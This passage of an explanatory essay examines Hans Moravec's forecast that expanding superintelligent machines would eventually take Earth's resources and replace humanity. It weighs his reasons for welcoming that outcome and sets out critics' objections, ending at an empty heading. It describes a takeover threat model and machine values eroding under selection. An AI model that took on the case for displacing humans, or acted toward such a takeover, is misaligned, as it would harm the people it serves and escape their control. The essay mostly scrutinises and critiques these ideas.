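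Wild machines could spare the resources for that protection. Earth intercepts only about half a billionth of the sun's light, so they could use nearly all of it and still leave enough for the reserve. They might even want to protect Earth. In 1993 Moravec expected ex-companies to keep much of corporate law in their constitutions and ex-humans to remain "humanly decent". But he also expected these core principles to evolve by natural selection. An Ex whose constitution makes it leave Earth alone gives up a little matter and energy that a less scrupulous neighbour could take. The reserve lasts only if every powerful neighbour keeps accepting that small loss, or if enough of them do to stop the others.

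Moravec told Platt that machines in space would eventually want Earth for their own purposes, and that humanity would not last long once they did. He predicted a "swift and painless" takeover, which Platt explains by a gap in intelligence so large that people wouldn't know what had happened to them.

A large gap makes a painless takeover possible, but not necessarily likely. Moravec also told Platt that machines would use all the available solar energy. If they built their collectors gradually and let no sunlight through to Earth, people would spend years watching the sky darken and their crops fail. To spare them this, the wild machines would have to convert Earth very quickly or make some effort to look after its inhabitants. Competition might make them act quickly, but they would look after people only out of whatever kindness was left in their constitutions.

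The competition argument from *Robot* therefore still applies to people on the reserve. Taxes and built-in law keep tame machines from outbidding humans for what they need to live. Wild machines don't pay those taxes, and the law constrains them less and less, so they can eventually take the land, matter and energy that the tame machines were protecting.

In his synopsis, Moravec offered humanity only "a comfortable retirement before we fade away". The plan could still do a great deal of good if that retirement lasted for centuries, since many generations could live and die in comfort before the Exes' expansion reached Earth. But he did not say how long it would last, and the faster the Exes grow, the fewer generations will benefit.

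## Why Moravec thought the outcome was good

Moravec expected biological humans to fade away, and he was cheerful about it. He never listed his reasons in one place, but seven recur in his books, essays and interviews. He saw the machines as our children, and he expected them to keep our values, seldom fight, lead more interesting lives than ours, and be able to recreate whatever they consume. He also thought that people who stay on Earth are doomed anyway and that nobody can stop progress. These reasons rest on different premises, so some could be wrong without undermining the rest.

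### Children of our minds

In his synopsis of *Robot*, Moravec admitted that the machines could soon "displace us from existence". He was less alarmed than most people because he saw the machines as our offspring, "ourselves in more potent form". Parents expect to die before their children and hope the children will do well. Moravec thought we should feel the same way about machines, and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". When Platt mentioned humanity's demise, Moravec replied that a new generation of children doesn't make the previous generation of adults extinct either.

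An obvious complaint is that machines don't carry our genes. Moravec had a good answer in his own family. Cancer treatment had left him infertile, and he was a stepfather to his wife's two children. Few people think a stepchild is less of a child for having different DNA. Platt asked whether the robots were a substitute for biological children, and Moravec said he had been obsessed with robots long before the illness. (He told Blair that as a boy he was very disappointed to realise he wasn't one.)

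The comparison works less well for how the parents die. Human parents grow old and die whether or not they have children, but in Moravec's forecast the children take the matter and energy that their parents need to live. Also, when one human generation dies, another is there to enjoy the things that people enjoy. So the comparison fits a slow change, in which people choose to have fewer babies and regard machines as their heirs, but not the takeover that Moravec described to Platt, in which people wouldn't know what had hit them.

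It also matters whether the children have any experiences, because if they don't, nobody has inherited the universe. Moravec told Platt that a robot with a model of human psychology would apply the same model to itself. It might say "I don't like to bump into things", meaning that collisions set off a penalty signal. He thought that if a robot seems conscious and says it is, nobody can prove otherwise. Nobody can prove that it is conscious either, and that uncertainty is a good reason to treat robots kindly, but not to let them replace everyone who we know is conscious.

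### Would the children keep our values?

In *Robot*, Moravec writes that intelligent machines will "share our goals and values". Machines that learn everything from people might well start out with those goals and values, but he also needed a reason to think they would keep them after leaving Earth. He gave two in *The Age of Robots*.

One reason is that an Ex would be cautious about changing its basic principles. It can test a new sensor in a simulation, but it can't easily test whether being more generous or more aggressive will benefit it over ten thousand years. Moravec therefore expected Exes to trust what had worked in the past. An Ex would divide its mind into a detailed design, which it changes constantly, and a constitution of general principles, which it deliberately leaves unquestioned. Occasionally, after long study or by accident, it might alter a clause or adopt part of another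 Ex's constitution. Ex-companies would begin with corporate law and ex-humans with ordinary decency. Moravec asked, "Why choose to become a psychopath?", suggesting that ex-humans would have little reason to abandon that decency.

His other reason was reputation. A person can keep up relationships with about two hundred people, but an Ex would have a memory like a credit bureau's, with room for billions of records. Cheating one partner would cost it the trust of the rest. Suppose a cheat gains G once but loses all its future trade, which is worth B per round. If each round has a probability δ of being followed by another, honesty pays as long as

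G < B × δ / (1 − δ).

When δ is 0.5, cheating is worthwhile for any prize worth more than one round of trade, but when δ is 0.999, the prize has to be worth more than 999 rounds. Moravec wrote that "in the land of immortals, reputation is a ponderous force." Exes could live for a very long time, so their δ should be close to 1.

This works only if everyone can tell who did what. Moravec's Exes divide, merge and trade entire personalities, so a cheat could split in two and leave its debts with one half. Dishonest builders already do something similar when they close one company and open another under a new name.

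Reputation also protects only those whose treatment matters to an Ex's trading partners. A farmer can have an excellent reputation among grain merchants however he treats the mice in his barn. Other Exes will trade less with an Ex that swindles them, but they might keep trading as before with one that dismantles an inhabited planet, unless they care about the inhabitants.

Ex-companies inherit only some human values, and not the ones most parents hope to pass on. People built them to obey the law and please customers, but they no longer have customers, so they keep only a drive to compete and some rules about contracts. Ex-humans would keep more of human life, but Moravec expected few of them to stay unchanged for long.

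The more serious problem is that Moravec himself expected selection to change the constitutions. He called them both the DNA and the moral code of the postbiological world. The comparison to DNA is worrying because ours has changed a great deal through evolution.

Change that is slow for these minds may not be reassuring, because it could still be fast by our standards. Moravec imagined minds that live through a subjective year every second. If such a mind changed its constitution once in ten thousand of its own years, it would do so about every three hours of ours. If each change kept 99.99 per cent of what we value, half of it would be gone after about 6,900 changes, or a little over two of our years.

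Moravec could reply that selection also produced human decency, among animals that needed each other's help. That is true, and something like honesty in trade may well evolve again among Exes. Selection is less likely to favor kindness to those who have nothing to offer, a point later writers on AI risk emphasized.

His forecast also requires selection to be strong enough to make Exes turn nearly everything they own into computers, because those that keep limbs or gardens fall behind, but too weak to strip them of inherited scruples that put them at a disadvantage. Scruples may be less of a handicap than gardens, but Moravec doesn't show that they are.

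### Fewer wars

Moravec expected conflict among the Exes, but he thought most of it would end in "mutually beneficial surrenders, compromises, joint ventures or mergers". Superintelligent opponents could often foresee who would win, so they would do better to agree on the result and save the energy of fighting.

A simple bargaining model supports him. Suppose two Exes want the same 100 units of matter. If they fight, the stronger has a 90 per cent chance of winning all of it, and each loses 10 units in the process. On average, the stronger gains 80 units by fighting and the weaker gains nothing. Both therefore do at least as well by agreeing to any division that gives the stronger between 80 and 100 units.

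The model predicts peace, but the peace may leave the weaker side with nothing. A side can expect worse terms the less able it is to fight, and humans would have almost nothing to bargain with.

The two sides also have to trust the deal. An Ex that will be ten times stronger next year can't easily promise to keep it, so its neighbour has a reason to attack while it still can. A merger solves this by leaving only one party. But Exes also eat their neighbours, and it is hard to say how that differs from a merger on bad terms. A universe with few wars is certainly better than one with many, but how much better depends on what happens to the losers.

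### Catastrophe on Earth

Moravec argued in 1978 that some disaster would eventually destroy any civilisation that stayed small. He later used the same argument against staying human. "Sooner or later," he told Platt, "something big will come along that we cannot deal with." He thought we could survive it by changing ourselves completely.

The premise is true in the long run, since the sun is slowly getting brighter and will make Earth uninhabitable in roughly a billion years. Even an extinction risk of one in 10,000 each century would leave humanity only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years.

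This is a good reason to move some people off Earth, watch for asteroids and prepare for epidemics. It is a weaker reason to let machines replace us, and it gives us no reason to hurry. At the same rate of risk, waiting a century before building the successors lowers humanity's chances by at most a hundredth of a percentage point. If people used the century to raise the odds from 50 to 51 per cent that the machines keep something we value, the gain would be at least a hundred times the loss.

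Moravec might answer that the greatest dangers come from human technology and are much more likely than an asteroid, which would make waiting riskier. But for anyone living on the reserve, the arrival of the Exes is itself the big thing that people can't deal with.

### Does it matter that nobody can stop it?

Moravec told Platt that progress is "inflicted on people" in the same way as evolution. He said that most of us would starve if we reversed it. That may be so, but people can keep existing technology, such as tractors, and still decide against building a new kind of machine.

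Even if Moravec was right that nobody can stop this outcome, that wouldn't make it good. Death has been unavoidable for everyone so far, and Moravec looked for a way to escape it rather than concluding that it was good.

Even if machines will replace us whatever we do, that isn't a reason to welcome it. Inevitability would affect what people should do, since it would make more sense to arrange the pensions than to argue about whether we should be replaced. It would also make the builders less blameworthy, because somebody else would have built the machines without them.

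Moravec didn't consistently believe that people were powerless. He told Platt that his forecast was "at least 50 percent probable", which leaves room for other outcomes. He also called "pushing things in the direction of expanded possibilities" the most productive use of his time, although pushing achieves nothing if the outcome is already fixed. At the end of *Mind Children*, he borrowed the biologist Richard Dawkins's image of evolution as a blind watchmaker, which designs without foresight. He wrote that we had gained partial sight and could use it to "guide the watchmaker's hand", which raises the question of where we want to guide it.

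Moravec told Platt that people would choose for themselves through what they bought. They would buy a robot that cleans the house, then one that learns, then one that seems conscious, and finally one that is cleverer than they are. When Platt asked about people who don't love progress, Moravec said, "they'll get used to it!" Each purchase might be sensible, but nobody who buys a cleaning robot has agreed to the conversion of the Earth, and someone who refuses to buy one gets the same future as everyone else.

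### More interesting stories

"Do we really want more of what we have now?" Moravec asked Platt. "More millennia of the same old human soap opera?" He thought people had already played out most of the interesting situations that human relationships allow. He saw life as "a set of stories" and thought greater minds would have far more interesting ones.

This reason makes the end of humanity look attractive, while most of his others only make it look tolerable, because we were doomed anyway or because nothing is really lost. It also has a strong intuition behind it. Few people wish that evolution had stopped at bacteria, and Moravec wrote in *Pigs in Cyberspace* that the affairs of the superminds will be to human concerns as ours are to those of bacteria. If it was good that something more complicated replaced a world of microbes, it might also be good for something more complicated to replace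 us.

We can make that comparison with bacteria because we know what our own lives are like from the inside, but we don't know what the superminds' lives would be like. A more complicated process isn't necessarily a better life.

Only humanity as a whole has played out the human situations. Someone who falls in love for the first time won't find it duller because others have done it before. How interesting something is is also a poor measure of how good it is. Most people would rather live through a good harvest than a war, even though the war usually makes a better story.

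Moravec's account of consciousness raises another doubt. In *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence*, Moravec (1998) suggests that our ancestors evolved ways to track each other's moods and tell stories about them, and at some point began telling stories about themselves. Consciousness may be mainly the story we tell ourselves about what we are doing and why. He calls it "a thin, often inaccurate veneer" over a great deal of unconscious processing.

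If that is right, a mind will have such a story only if it has some use for one. Exes that bargain and worry about their reputations might. But the minds in the cyberspace have to compete for every bit of memory, and many of them will be specialists that only design circuits or check accounts. Competition could therefore leave a universe with a huge amount of thinking and few such stories.

### Bringing back what is lost

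Moravec's most hopeful reason is that the cyberspace bubble wouldn't really destroy anything. *The Senses Have No Future* describes it "memorizing the old universe as it consumes it", with far more storage than it needs to do so. Old spacecraft, alien biospheres and people on Earth would carry on inside it as simulations, unaware that anything had happened. Moravec thought they would even be safer than before, because powerful minds would be looking after them.

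Moravec expected the machines to want to replay human history. He told Platt that they would be interested in us for the same reason that we are interested in the origins of life. Even a slight interest would be enough, because minds so large and long-lived could replay all of human history many times with a tiny fraction of their attention.

Moravec's case depends on pattern identity, the view that a person is a pattern rather than the matter that carries it. "You are not dead until the last copy is erased," he wrote in *Dualism Through Reductionism*. On this view, the people the machines simulate are the original people, still alive. If the view is wrong, the machines have killed everyone and kept only copies.

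Even if pattern identity is true, somebody has to record the pattern first. Scanning billions of brains takes time, and Moravec's Exes are racing to expand. An Ex that scans a planet's inhabitants before using the planet gets less done than one that skips this step. Perhaps scanning is so fast that the delay hardly matters, but competition gives no reason to expect that.

In *Mind Children*, Moravec predicted that superintelligent archaeologists would rebuild even people who died long ago "in near-perfect detail at any stage of their life", using documents, genetic material, the memories of associates and measurements of buried objects down to single atoms. A blog post in The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, objects that such evidence is thin and external, so a simulated Isaac Newton would be closer to a caricature than to the man. A cinema ticket, for example, suggests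 that someone saw a film but doesn't show what they thought of it.

Moravec's own figures show how little evidence there is. He allowed up to 10¹⁵ bits for a human brain and about a billion for human DNA. Newton left roughly ten million words of writing, which adds another half a billion bits. Together, the DNA and the writing amount to less than two millionths of the bits in a brain. Even if general knowledge about human beings could supply 99.9 per cent of the brain, a trillion bits would still be missing.

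Moravec told Platt that the machines could fill them in by tracing atomic events backward in time. But some of the evidence is now out of reach. The light that bounced off Newton's face and out through the window has been travelling for more than three hundred years, and machines expanding even slightly slower than light will never catch it.

*Resurrection through simulation*, a later forum post, gives a better defence. If identity is a matter of degree, a partial reconstruction is a partial success, and the closer the better. This is in the spirit of pattern identity, since Moravec himself thought that an out-of-date backup would save most of a person. But it no longer claims that nothing is lost, only that part of the person is saved. That part might be small for a medieval peasant who left no writing and whose grave nobody can find.

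The machines could also simulate every possible person, including the peasant, but they wouldn't know which one was him. Moravec's 1998 essay compares this to a library that contains all possible books. To find a particular book in it, you have to choose the first letter, then the second, and so on to the end, so finding the book takes as much work as writing it.

Being brought back could also mean suffering again. Moravec expected the replays to include faithful renditions, "artistic variations" and complete fictions. A faithful replay of the fourteenth century includes the Black Death. If a simulated life counts as a real life, each such replay kills the plague's victims again, and if it doesn't, the machines haven't saved anybody. Moravec could hope that kind machines would edit out the worst parts. That would be good for the victims, but their lives would no longer be the ones they had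 lived.

### Are we in a simulation already?

Moravec reasoned that our history happens at most once in the original, but the machines recreate it any number of times, so this moment is probably one of the recreations. In 1992 he wrote that it "almost certainly is", and that it is most likely a complete fabrication. Three years later he told Platt that the chance of things being as they seem was "essentially negligible".

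If there are N faithful replays, and you have no way of telling which version you are in, the chance that you are in the original is

1 / (N + 1).

If our history is replayed 999 times, the chance that we are living in the original is one in a thousand. Moravec made this argument eleven years before the philosopher Nick Bostrom published his well-known simulation argument. Bostrom was more careful, because he left open the possibilities that almost no civilisation gets far enough to run such simulations, or that almost none wants to.

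Moravec's formula assumes that the replays will happen. Suppose there is only an even chance of that, which is close to the lowest probability he gave Platt for his forecast. If there are no replays, we must be in the original, so on this simple reckoning the chance that we are in the original is at least a half, however large N is. To make it negligible, Moravec would also have to assume that we are more likely to find ourselves in a universe with more people like us, and philosophers disagree about that.

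The argument also weakens its own evidence. Moravec believed in future simulations because of what he knew about computers and physics. If this world is a fabrication, those facts may be fabrications too, and we can infer little from them about what machines outside our world can do.

Moravec didn't think the conclusion that we are already simulated should change how anyone lives. "To a simulated entity, the simulation is reality," he wrote, and the entity has to live by the simulation's rules. If he was right, that is mildly comforting about the future, because life in a simulation is as good as the life we have now. But someone outside could edit or end the simulation.

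### "Mind Fire"

In "Mind Fire", the last chapter of *Robot*, Moravec goes beyond simulated worlds and questions whether a world needs a computer, or anything else, to exist. His synopsis says that physical law "loses its primacy to purposes, goals, interpretations and God knows what else". *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence* gives the reasoning at length. It refers to "this book", so it seems to come from the chapter, although Moravec had published a version in the online magazine Telepolis in June 1996.

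Moravec (1999), in *Existence as Ascription*, retells the first steps as a story. He assumes that a mind in a computer can be conscious and that a virtual world can be as vivid as the physical one. An experimenter puts such a mind in such a world and builds a translating box to talk to it. On the way home, the experimenter is killed and the box is destroyed. The computer keeps running, but nobody knows that anyone is inside. Years later, someone finds the experimenter's notes and builds a new box, and the mind gives a long account of what it has been doing. Moravec concludes that the mind existed all along because it was observing itself.

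Moravec next argues that the machinery hardly matters. The same simulation could run on chips or on paper tape, quickly or slowly, and the person inside wouldn't notice. A process simulates a world if some translation turns its states into events in that world. But a large enough table can translate anything into anything. If a table translates a clock's first tick as Anna waking up, the second as her drinking her coffee and the third as her missing her bus, then under that table the clock simulates Anna's morning.

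Moravec saw no natural line between proper translations and silly ones, so he accepted them all. Given the right translation table, he thought, the jostling atoms in a rock are a thinking mind. And if the table supplies everything that makes the rock a mind, the rock is unnecessary. Every possible world that contains conscious observers is then as real to them as ours is to us, and the physical world is just the one we are in. This is a version of Plato's view that numbers and shapes exist whether or not anyone draws them.

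The weak step is the move from accepting some translations to accepting all of them. Another table could turn the same three ticks into Anna's wedding, so we can't learn anything about Anna from the clock. In an ordinary simulation, the machine works out each state from the one before, and it would do something different if Anna left the house earlier. Moravec replied that a table can cover this too, like a book that sends readers to a different page for each answer, but that only makes the table bigger. It seems at least as reasonable to conclude that the clock was never simulating Anna, even if nobody can say exactly which translations should count.

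If all possible worlds are real, it is puzzling that ours is so orderly. Moravec thought we are most likely to find ourselves in the simplest world that could contain us, just as someone who types digits at random will produce 5 much sooner than 53783425456, which needs eleven digits to come out right. Our brains evolved under certain physical laws, so the simplest way for our experience to continue is for those laws to continue as well.

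A mind that could rebuild itself might weaken this connection. Moravec imagined a body with a knob that adjusts it to a slightly higher speed of light. If its owner turned the knob, they could exist only in a universe where light really was faster, so they would find themselves in one, although their friends would see them die. Moravec admitted that the knob would probably break, but he thought that minds with fine control over large parts of the universe might learn to move between worlds deliberately, and that their purposes would then come to matter more than physics.

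He thought everyone makes one such journey anyway. When a brain stops working, its consciousness can continue under the old laws only through more and more coincidences, so some other world becomes the simplest one that contains it. "We will always find ourselves in worlds where we exist," he wrote. Perhaps we wake up in the mind of a superintelligent successor, or somewhere more like a dream. This goes far beyond pattern identity, because nobody has to record or rebuild the pattern. It also requires some way to weigh one possible world against another, which a random typist doesn't provide. Nobody left behind could check the idea, because they would only see the person die.

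### The Omega Point

Moravec still wondered how a few creatures on one small planet could give meaning to a universe 10⁴⁰ times as massive as they are. He found a possible answer in the work of Frank Tipler and the cosmologist John Barrow. They assumed the universe would one day stop expanding and collapse. By then intelligence would have spread everywhere and merged into one mind, which would use the energy of the collapse to think faster and faster. Tipler called the end of this process the Omega Point, a name he took from the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin.

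The collapse takes a finite time, but the mind can have infinitely many thoughts. Suppose a time T is left. The mind thinks n thoughts in the first half of it, n more in half of what remains, and so on. The times add up to

T/2 + T/4 + T/8 + … = T,

while the thoughts add up to n + n + n + …, which has no limit. Moravec reports that Tipler and Barrow expected even more computation in each step than in the one before. The mind would have enough time and information to recreate and perfect every moment of the past, and they suggested that this final act of appreciation is what makes our universe real. Dewdney read "Mind Fire" as presenting the Omega Point as the logical outcome of evolution.

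In *The Physics of Immortality*, Tipler argues that the dead will be resurrected as computer emulations and live for ever, though he admits that he doesn't yet believe the theory. In *Critical Notice*, a review of the book, the philosopher Graham Oppy objects that a perfect representation of a person is still only a representation. A robot with the right behaviour might do better, but there could be a different robot for every minute of your life, and probably none of them would be causally connected to you. Moravec would accept the duplicates, as he did with the matter transmitter. Oppy also points out that all the information about the past comes together only at the Omega Point, when no time is left to build anyone.

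The discovery that cosmic expansion is accelerating has since made a collapse look unlikely. Moravec's account of existence doesn't need one, because *Existence as Ascription* says that our universe exists by interpreting itself and doesn't mention a final mind. But without a collapse, he would lose the most consoling part of the picture, in which someone eventually remembers everybody. Moravec grew up Catholic and rebelled as a teenager, but he told Platt that his ideas about resurrection were in some ways close to those of early theologians.

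### If every world already exists

Moravec noticed that his theory had "scary moral implications". If every possible life is already real, simulating people in pain doesn't create any new pain. "The suffering preexists in the underlying Platonic worlds; authors merely look on," he wrote. He thought cruelty in the physical world was still worse than cruelty in a novel, but only because its consequences spread and can't be undone. Torturing simulated people might warp whoever watches, or the victims might escape into the network as "angry demons".

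Most people would take this as a sign that the theory is wrong somewhere. It also badly weakens Moravec's case for the machines. If suffering preexists, so does happiness, and a machine that resurrects the dead is also only observing. The more interesting stories already exist, whether or not anyone turns a planet into a computer to run them. Even an asteroid couldn't end anyone's life from their own point of view. It is hard to see how Moravec can believe both that the Exes make the universe better and that every possible world exists anyway.

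## The first critics, 1988 to 2001

Two of the best-known attacks on *Mind Children* are dated 1 February 1990. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose published one in The New York Review of Books, and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum delivered the other as a lecture in Klagenfurt, Austria. Penrose thought Moravec was probably wrong about minds, while Weizenbaum didn't much care whether Moravec was right because he thought the idea was dangerous. Reviewers of *Robot* later repeated both complaints and added doubts about software.

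### Penrose and the uploaded patient

Penrose used the word "horrific" twice, both times about the robot surgeon's uploading operation. Moravec meant the patient's test button to be reassuring. Penrose answered that the brain works so subtly that a patient might not notice losing a small part of it. As the surgeon removed more, less of the person would be left to notice anything, so the patient could fade away while reporting at every step that all was well.

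If the program works, Moravec's patient wouldn't start forgetting names and dropping cups, as someone losing brain tissue soon would. So Penrose's worry is serious only if the program can do the brain's work without being conscious, or can't do the work at all. He thought both possibilities deserved attention and complained that Moravec had considered neither.

Moravec held the strong AI view that thought and consciousness are both computation, whether neurons, chips or cogwheels carry it out. The philosopher John Searle believed a computer could in principle imitate everything a brain does without being conscious. Penrose believed that the brain uses physical processes no computation can imitate, and he spelled out what each of the three views implies for the future.

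| View | Could computers match us? | Would they be conscious? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong AI (Moravec) | Yes | Yes | Something like Moravec's forecast |
| Searle | Yes | No | Unconscious robots rule the planet |
| Penrose | No | No | People stay in charge |

The result in the middle row is the worst, and from outside it would look exactly like the result in the row above. Robots would go on building, trading and talking about their feelings, but no one would be conscious to enjoy any of it. Penrose therefore found it "somewhat disconcerting" that Moravec ignored Searle, who had been arguing for his own view for years.

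### Weizenbaum and the "final solution"

Platt reports that Weizenbaum considered *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, but doesn't say why. Weizenbaum had given his reasons in the Klagenfurt lecture, *Künstliche Intelligenz als Endlösung der Menschenfrage* ("Artificial Intelligence as the Final Solution of the Human Question") (Weizenbaum, 1990). The title deliberately echoes the Nazis' name for the murder of Europe's Jews. Weizenbaum was Jewish and had fled Germany in 1936, at 13. He later became a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist.

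Weizenbaum told his audience that he had read about 25 reviews of the book and that every reviewer asked whether Moravec's machines were feasible. He doubted that they were but thought the question unimportant. He feared the belief that a person is only a pattern and that little would be lost if people disappeared. Anyone who accepts this, he argued, may come to think that a nuclear war wouldn't be so bad, since humanity is going to vanish anyway.

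Weizenbaum had met the belief about twenty years before Moravec's book, at a seminar at his university. The participants discussed whether people should be loyal to humanity or to intelligence in the universe if the two ever conflicted. He recalled that he was the only one who voted for humanity.

A decade later, in *Das Menschenbild der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (Pörksen, 2000), a German interviewer asked Weizenbaum what Moravec could possibly have in common with the Nazis. Weizenbaum conceded that Moravec didn't practise the Hitler salute in front of a mirror every morning. But the Nazis had called Jews vermin, which made it easier to kill them. Weizenbaum thought that calling the brain a mere "meat machine", as his MIT colleague Marvin Minsky did, also took away a reason to respect people. He didn't mind scientists describing people as information processors, as long as they didn't add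 that people are nothing else.

Pörksen wasn't convinced. We have long called the heart a pump, he pointed out, and people can hear a metaphor without obeying it.

The comparison is unfair to Moravec. He wanted to give everyone a pension and thought human patterns were worth preserving, while the Nazis chose people they regarded as vermin and killed them. But Weizenbaum was right that Moravec's arguments make human extinction easier to accept, as Moravec intended. They might also make people more willing to harm others, but Weizenbaum gave no example of this.

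Killheffer (1999), reviewing *Robot* for the magazine Fantasy & Science Fiction, made a gentler version of the ethical objection. He had always been enthusiastic about artificial intelligence and agreed with Moravec's reasoning in principle, so he was surprised by how strongly he resisted the conclusion. He asked why anyone would choose a future in which humans never reach the stars, and decided that "no species should accept extinction without a fight". He also noticed that Moravec's superintelligences behave a lot like American companies. This is a good point about the cyberspace economy, because even if competition may be hard to avoid, there is no obvious reason for it to involve banks and commissions.

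Moravec acknowledged the hostility in *Robot*, writing that "an angry few" reviewers of his earlier book had used words like "nightmare" and "immoral" (quoted in Easton, 1999, in *The Reference Library*). *Robot* answers nine objections to machine intelligence, modelled on a list that the mathematician Alan Turing published in 1950. One is that thinking machines must be impossible because the consequences would be too dreadful.

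Moravec easily answered that bad argument, but Weizenbaum and Killheffer didn't make it. They thought people shouldn't build such machines, which is a reasonable view even if the machines are possible. Moravec's answer to them has to come from his reasons for thinking that the outcome was good or that nobody could prevent it.

### Can a machine understand anything?

The philosopher McGinn (1999) reviewed *Robot* and two other books for the New York Times in *Hello, HAL*. He enjoyed the forecast as "good knockabout stuff" but thought Moravec's account of consciousness was confused and incomprehensible. He relied on Searle's "Chinese Room" thought experiment, in which someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following a book of rules. The replies are so good that people outside think they are talking to a Chinese speaker, but the person in the room has no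 idea what any of it means. Searle concluded that following a program isn't enough for understanding.

Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. "Hello, HAL"*, replied that Searle was looking for the understanding in the wrong place. The person following the rules by hand would be a cog in a vast paper machine, and the understanding would be in the changing pattern of symbols on the paper. Each second of conversation might take 50,000 years and billions of notes. If anything, 50,000 years is too low. By Moravec's own estimate, a brain does the work of 100 trillion instructions a second, which would take about three million years at one instruction per second.

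The room's absurd size is a good reason to distrust our intuitions about it. We would find it hard to tell whether the paper understands anything, but the room's size doesn't show that it does.

Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil*, tried to supply what was missing. When we treat something as a person, we attribute to it, among other abilities, the ability to attribute thoughts and feelings to others. Something with that ability can also attribute them to itself, and Moravec argued that this gives it an inner life of its own, regardless of what others believe.

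However, a one-line program can print "I am in pain", and nobody believes it. Moravec could reply that such a program doesn't really attribute pain to itself, because it has no model of pain or of itself. That seems right, but then the model has to explain the experience, and Searle would ask why having a model of pain would make a program feel pain.

Reviewers also objected to the consequences of this view. Holt (1998), in *Dr. Moravec's Cabinet of Wonders*, repeated an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam that, under a suitable interpretation, a waterfall runs every program. Moravec was willing to accept this, as he was with the rock in "Mind Fire". Holt asked why the robots should bother to turn the universe into mind if it already is mind.

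The letter about Searle suggests an answer. Moravec says there that the interpretations needed to find minds in rocks are far too complex for us to use, so those minds can't affect us. On Moravec's theory, then, the Exes would replace minds that nobody can meet with minds that can talk to each other, but they wouldn't add any minds to the universe.

Penrose claimed that computers could never match human understanding, so he needed a different argument. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) he based the claim on a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel. For any machine that certifies mathematical statements and never makes a mistake, we can construct a statement G that amounts to "this machine will never certify G". If the machine certified G, G would be false and the machine would have made a mistake. So the machine never certifies G, which means G is true. Penrose concluded that we can see a truth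 that the machine can't certify.

Moravec had already published a *Letter from Moravec to Penrose* (1992), and this time he replied with a comic dialogue. Moravec (1995), in *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains*, imagines a future in which robots keep Penrose alive out of gratitude. His failure to prove that machines can't think has convinced everyone that they can, and the robots celebrate his birthday as their biggest holiday. One of them gives him this sentence:

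"Penrose must err to believe this sentence."

If the sentence is true, Penrose makes a mistake by believing it, because that is what it means. If it is false, he makes a mistake by believing something false. Believing it is a mistake for him either way, so the sentence is true, and everyone but Penrose can safely say so. This doesn't make Penrose less intelligent than everyone else, and for the same reason G doesn't make the machine less intelligent than us.

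Moravec's joke exposes a real weakness. We can know G is true only if we know the machine never makes a mistake. Nobody could know that about a program as complicated as a mind, and human mathematicians certainly make mistakes.

Programs have also done better at mathematics than Penrose's view would suggest. Case mentions a program at Argonne National Laboratory that settled a question about Boolean algebras that had been open for more than fifty years, and AI systems have since proved much harder theorems. If Penrose replied that they did so without understanding, he would be giving up his own view for Searle's, on which machines can do everything we do. The future he called dismal would then be possible again.

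### Hardware without software

Holt was willing to believe that computers would become as powerful as brains within about twenty years, but he thought software was the bigger obstacle. Deep Blue could beat Kasparov at chess, but no computer could pick up the pieces and move them as a child does. Programs also lacked common sense. Holt wrote that the best medical program of the day would prescribe penicillin for a broken bicycle. Common sense was hard to program because even a trivial decision can depend on an enormous number of facts about the world.

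Penrose had raised a related doubt about comparing computers with animals. A spider's nervous system does only what a spider needs, so a general-purpose computer would have to be far more powerful to do the same things. Moravec's comparisons might therefore make machines look closer to animals than they were.

Moravec turned out to be more right than Holt about common sense. Language models can correctly answer that bicycles don't need antibiotics, and they learned to do so from huge amounts of text and computing power, without anyone listing the facts one by one. Holt's point about the chess pieces has held up better, since robots still lag behind language models.

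Holt also doubted that anyone would pay for a humanlike robot, because unskilled labour can already produce a human being, a complex and easily programmed machine, at low cost. The joke isn't a strong economic argument. A robot that cost $60,000 and worked 6,000 hours a year for five years would cost $2 an hour, plus power and repairs, and a person in a rich country can't live on $2 an hour.

Case thought the history of artificial intelligence gave Moravec little support, but he took the prediction about jobs very seriously. Moravec pictured the world's workforce as a triangle, with low-paid jobs at the wide base and elite ones at the tip. Robots would enter at the base and push people up and out. Case saw computers entering in the middle instead, where they replaced skilled production workers and middle managers. The jobs left were either too difficult for a machine or too badly paid to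 be worth automating. He expected machines to drive people out through both the top and the bottom as the technology improved.

### Where the science ends

Penrose's main complaint was that *Mind Children* didn't separate established facts from wild speculation. He enjoyed science fiction and thought it could be useful to scientists, but he wanted Moravec to say where it began. One example of the speculation was a computer with 10³⁰ times the power of a human mind, made from the material of a neutron star, the extremely dense remnant of a collapsed star.

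Penrose especially criticized the plan to bring back the dead by running the equations of physics backward, much as astronomers work out where a planet used to be. He called it "a total misconception" because nobody could measure the present accurately enough.

The difference between planets and people is how quickly errors grow. Errors about planets grow so slowly that ordinary measurements are good enough for thousands of years. But suppose that errors in a calculation about the air in a room double with each day the computer goes back. To reconstruct the room as it was a year ago, the computer would need starting measurements 2³⁶⁵, or about 10¹¹⁰, times more accurate than the final picture. A faster computer would speed up the arithmetic but wouldn't improve the measurements.

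Other readers disagreed about whether Moravec's boldness was a fault. Platt quotes the reviewer Poovan Murugesan, who accused him of "irresponsible optimism". Platt also quotes the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who compared Moravec with other technological optimists and praised him as "beyond their wildest extremes".

By the time of *Robot*, Moravec was more careful. In his synopsis he warns that the available tools for looking into the far future are "totally inadequate". Dewdney, who liked the book, noticed passages in which Moravec admits that his predictions may be as wrong as Jules Verne's. This caution answers part of Penrose's complaint. It also makes the late chapters a much weaker reason to act now, because a reader deciding whether to support the research needs to know how likely the outcome is.

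Some of the forecast can still be tested, such as whether computing power keeps growing or robots learn to clean a kitchen. Nobody in 1999 could observe an Ex, but critics could ask whether Moravec's conclusions followed from his assumptions about competition.

### Joy's case for giving up research

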